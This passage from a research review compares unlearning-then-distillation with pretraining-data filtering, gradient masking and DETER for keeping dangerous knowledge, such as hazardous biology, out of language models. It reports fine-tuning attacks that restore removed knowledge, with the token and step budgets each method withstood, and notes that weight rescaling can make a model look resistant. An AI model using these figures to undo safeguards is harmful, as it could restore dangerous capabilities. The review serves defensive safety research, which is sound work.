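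The comparison between distilled students and models trained on filtered data is less tightly controlled. In the language task, Lee and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.00004 by the end of pretraining, but only to 0.0007 by the end of distillation from the unlearned teachers. The two kinds of model could therefore have ended up with weights that respond differently to fine-tuning. Trying ten learning rates in the attack reduces this concern, because it can compensate for a difference that affects all the weights equally, though not for an imbalance between queries and keys.

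Still, a fresh student should contain less of the forgotten information than its teacher, because the teacher can pass on hidden knowledge only through its outputs. This is a stronger argument than slow relearning alone. But the students in Lee and colleagues' experiments also processed the forget text during distillation, and that text may have left traces in their weights even though the teacher's predictions were uninformative.

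In a better experiment, researchers would add invented, unrelated facts to a small model's pretraining data, make the model unlearn them, and distill it into a fresh student. They could then retrain the teacher, the student and an oracle on some of the facts and test them on the rest, using whichever rescaling and learning rate worked best against each model. If the student scored no better than the oracle, that would be much stronger evidence of removal than a slow relearning curve. A broad skill such as Korean doesn't divide into independent facts, so researchers would still have to rely on relearning speed, and the comparison with the oracle would be only as good as the attacks they tried on both models.

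## How does it compare with keeping the knowledge out during pretraining?

A developer that keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start has no remnants to remove later. Recent methods do this by filtering the training data, by confining the unwanted knowledge to weights the developer can delete, or by training against it throughout pretraining. Most of these methods have been tested on larger models than Unlearn-and-Distill has, and they add far less compute than it does. But the developer must choose what to keep out before pretraining begins, while distillation can start from an existing model.

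### Filtering whole documents

The largest test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the total. One version of the filter removed all flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. The classifier took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and filtering didn't measurably lower the models' general abilities.

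O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, which took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards the team added after pretraining. Those safeguards also failed quickly under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did nothing to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

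O'Brien and colleagues still consider 10,000 steps a modest obstacle, because someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. How hard it is to get depends on the subject, and it was easy to get for the viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues studied. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless call strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues made the unfiltered model look similarly resistant just by rescaling its weights.

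A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, prevented this, although no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. A student distilled from a MaxEnt teacher might behave more like the models with circuit breaking, because it trains on forbidden text and learns to make uninformative predictions on it. This hasn't been tested, and fine-tuning might quickly undo any resistance the student has.

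### Filtering individual tokens

An article about hydroponic farming may mention in passing that fresh vegetables can carry salmonella. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, excluded only the relevant tokens. In their milder version, called loss masking, those tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the stronger version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the text.

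The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the compute.

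The advantage was much smaller under attack. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on PubMed text until each matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. At the largest model size, this took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning with RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models, but that loss fell steeply almost at once. As in the oracle-matching experiment, a model's behavior before the attack was a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning it would withstand.

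Labeling errors are the main practical difficulty with filtering pretraining data. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text and training larger models, but this somewhat weakened the models' other abilities.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designed Selective Gradient Masking, described in *Beyond Data Filtering*, to tolerate such errors. The method reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, that part was 1 of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately.

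Text labeled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text that is clearly wanted, the developer switches those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled text updates the whole model as usual. After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Once the reserved weights handle a subject, training on unlabeled text about it also changes mainly those weights, so a missed label does less harm. In a test on a 64-million-weight model, the researchers wanted to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as a normal model learns from about 965,000 Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

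The main robustness test tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model's biology loss down to that of an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after RMU. The attacker needed 85 million tokens when only the biology articles were filtered out, and 92 million when related subjects such as medicine and chemistry were filtered out too.

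Selective Gradient Masking was no harder to attack than the strict filter, but it preserved more knowledge of related subjects. The original training data contained only about 137 million biology tokens, and the attacker had to supply two-thirds as many. The method needed 5 to 6 percent more compute to reach the same general performance.

### Suppressing the knowledge throughout pretraining

*DETER*, a method from Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, combines filtering with active suppression. A classifier ranks documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones, which make up 20 percent of all tokens. The most medical quarter of the removed text is used as a forget set. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step raises the model's loss on this text, as GradDiff's forget term does. The extra steps add about 2 percent to the compute.

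Glarou and Jaggi used the same kind of PubMed attack as Rathi and Radford. These are the results for models with about 1 billion weights:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20 |

RMU started from the filtered model here, so its result shows how much RMU adds to filtering. This explains RMU's slight lead over filtering in the paper's test at 113 million weights, so the lead doesn't mean that RMU alone is more durable than filtering.

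DETER's advantage over filtering grew from a factor of 3 at 113 million weights to a factor of 20 at about 1 billion. DETER's loss on general text stayed within 0.04 of the unfiltered model's at every size. The experiments covered only one subject, and each model had one pretraining run.

Even the largest of these budgets, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.010 percent of the model's pretraining tokens, or about 51 fine-tuning steps. The filtered model needed two or three steps. If failure means matching the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, every method failed within the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi tried.

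But a model can match that loss more easily than it can learn medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the models with 521 million weights predicted the correct answers to medical questions. The filtered model's loss on those answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the attack and 1.54 above it when the PubMed losses matched. It had probably learned the style and common vocabulary of medical papers without learning the facts. The DETER model's gap fell from 5.33 to 2.32, which was still larger than the filtered model's. The token counts therefore show how fast models learn to predict PubMed text, but not how much training would make them medically competent.

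### Is distilling an unlearned model just another way to filter?

Fabien Roger, who criticized UNDO's cost, also questioned whether distilling an unlearned model is really different from filtering. As he understands RMU, the unlearned model follows roughly this rule for a text $x$:

$$p_{\text{unlearned}}(x) \approx \begin{cases} \text{noise} & \text{if } x \text{ looks harmful} \\ p_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

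A student of this model learns nothing useful from text that looks harmful and copies the original model on everything else. The unlearned model therefore acts as a classifier, and a developer could get the same result by training an ordinary classifier and skipping the text it flags. Roger thought the main benefit of RMU might be that it saves compute by using one model to both classify text and teach the student. He suspected that other methods, such as adding a small classifier to the teacher, would take even less compute.

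The UNDO team answered that distillation on filtered text isn't equivalent, because a teacher that still has the skill can leak it through its logits on harmless text. They saw unlearning before distillation as the counterpart of filtering before ordinary pretraining, which has no teacher to leak the skill. Roger replied that an unlearned teacher would leak in the same places, because on harmful text that RMU misses, the model still predicts almost exactly what the original would. He was about 60 percent sure of this. The team guessed that small differences in the unlearned model's predictions on harmless text matter, but had not tested this.

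The limited evidence fits Roger's view. Both approaches worked when the skill was Korean, and both had trouble in TinyStories settings, where the wanted and unwanted text were much more alike. But one TinyStories test measured what the student could do immediately, while the other measured how well it held up under a relearning attack.

The team's other replies concern practical advantages of unlearning. The first is that it needs very few labels. Roger replied that a classifier also needs only a small labeled sample, and later work supports this. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on 8.2 million tokens, or about 0.02 percent of what a model with 1.8 billion weights would train on at the usual 20 tokens per weight. Other AI models supplied the labels, but Rathi and Radford note that those models were far more capable than the ones they trained, and a developer of the most capable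 model may not have a better one to do the labeling.

The second advantage over filtering before the first pretraining run is that a developer can act after discovering a dangerous capability. Lee argues that such capabilities often come from unexpected combinations of harmless knowledge, so a developer may not know what to filter until it sees what the finished model can do. But a developer could also build a classifier after the discovery and use it to choose the text or targets for distillation. And if the capability does come from combining harmless knowledge, the student will learn that knowledge from the unlearned teacher and may be able to combine it again.

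The third is that a developer can test and adjust the unlearned model before distilling it. Roger replied that the developer would have to check the model's predictions on the relevant pretraining text, because shallow unlearning can leave informative predictions behind. He thought this would reveal about as much as checking whether a classifier flags the same text. Small trial runs can also help test a filter, since Rathi and Radford found that the effects of filtering changed predictably with model size.

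An experiment could settle the main disagreement. Researchers would run the original and unlearned models on the same text and flag every position where their predictions differ greatly. They would then train four fresh students, which differ only in what they learn to predict:

| Student | Target on flagged text | Target on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Unlearn-and-Distill | Unlearned model's predictions | Unlearned model's predictions |
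| Mixed teacher | Unlearned model's predictions | Original model's predictions |
| Filtered distillation | None | Original model's predictions |
| Filtered pretraining | None | The actual next token |

If Roger is right, the mixed-teacher student will relearn no faster than the ordinary Unlearn-and-Distill student. If it relearns faster, unlearning must also be removing useful information from predictions that it barely changes, as the team suspected. Comparing the mixed-teacher and filtered-distillation students would show whether learning to predict noise protects any better than skipping the text. Adding filtered pretraining to the comparison would show how much the original model's predictions leak about the unwanted skill. The researchers should test both RMU and MaxEnt, on an easily separated skill like Korean and on one that overlaps heavily with wanted skills.

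### Unlearning losses during pretraining

Roger also proposed using unlearning losses during pretraining. A filter gives harmful tokens a loss of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. He suggested reversing the sign of their loss instead, so that training lowers their probability. Another participant in the discussion recalled, without citing a source, a finding that this damages general abilities.

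DETER is close to what Roger proposed, and its results support the idea. In a model with 521 million weights, relearning took 13.5 times as many tokens after DETER as after filtering. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of loss to the same documents after pretraining, with an added term to protect other abilities, the factor was only 1.06. Most of the gain therefore came from applying the loss during pretraining.

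The worry about damage was also justified for one version of the method. The optimizer, the part of the training program that turns slopes into weight changes, keeps running averages of past slopes. Glarou and Jaggi tested a model with 113 million weights. When the ordinary and suppression steps shared those averages, the model's final loss on biology papers was 25.6 higher than the unfiltered model's. With separate averages, it was only 0.57 higher, and resistance to relearning was about the same. Roger's formula puts both kinds of text into one loss, so a straightforward implementation would share the averages.

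At 113 million weights, gradient ascent also gave a better balance between resistance and general performance than six other losses. These included MaxEnt and two that used distillation to pull the model's medical predictions toward those of a weaker model. Gradient ascent may not make the best teacher for Unlearn-and-Distill, though, because a student copies whatever predictions the teacher ends up with, while later steps on ordinary text during pretraining can repair the damage gradient ascent does.

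### Which method fits which developer?

A developer that is about to pretrain a model and already knows what to exclude has little reason to wait and distill instead of filtering the data. Filtering adds very little compute, and DETER suggests that a little more compute can add resistance. Even if the developer discovers the problem later, pretraining again on filtered data takes about as much compute as distilling into a fresh network of the same size. Distillation makes most sense when the developer was going to distill the model anyway, or can suppress the skill in a teacher but can't reliably find the training text that produced the skill.

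No published study has tested all these methods against the same attack. The tests below used different subjects, attack data and definitions of recovery, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

| Method | What needs labels | When to decide | Added compute | How researchers tested robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | A sample to build the filter, which then screens every document | Before pretraining | Under 1% for the classifier | WMDP biology scores during up to 10,000 steps on biology papers |
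| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | A sample to train the classifier, which then labels every token | Before pretraining | A small fraction of pretraining | PubMed tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's medical loss |
| Selective Gradient Masking (Shilov and colleagues) | Clear examples of wanted and unwanted text; the rest can stay unlabeled | Before pretraining | 5–6% | Biology tokens needed to match an ordinary model's biology loss, with other text mixed in |
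| *DETER* | A sample to train the classifier, which then ranks every document | Before pretraining, though suppression can start partway through | About 2%, plus filtering | PubMed tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's PubMed loss |
| Unlearn-and-Distill (Lee and colleagues) | Under 0.01% of the pretraining data | After pretraining, before distillation | About as many steps as pretraining | Korean loss or arithmetic accuracy during 500 steps at several learning rates |
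| UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | About 0.01% of the pretraining data | After pretraining | 60–80% as many steps as retraining, at its strongest setting | The same tests, plus several attacks on WMDP knowledge in Gemma-2-2B |
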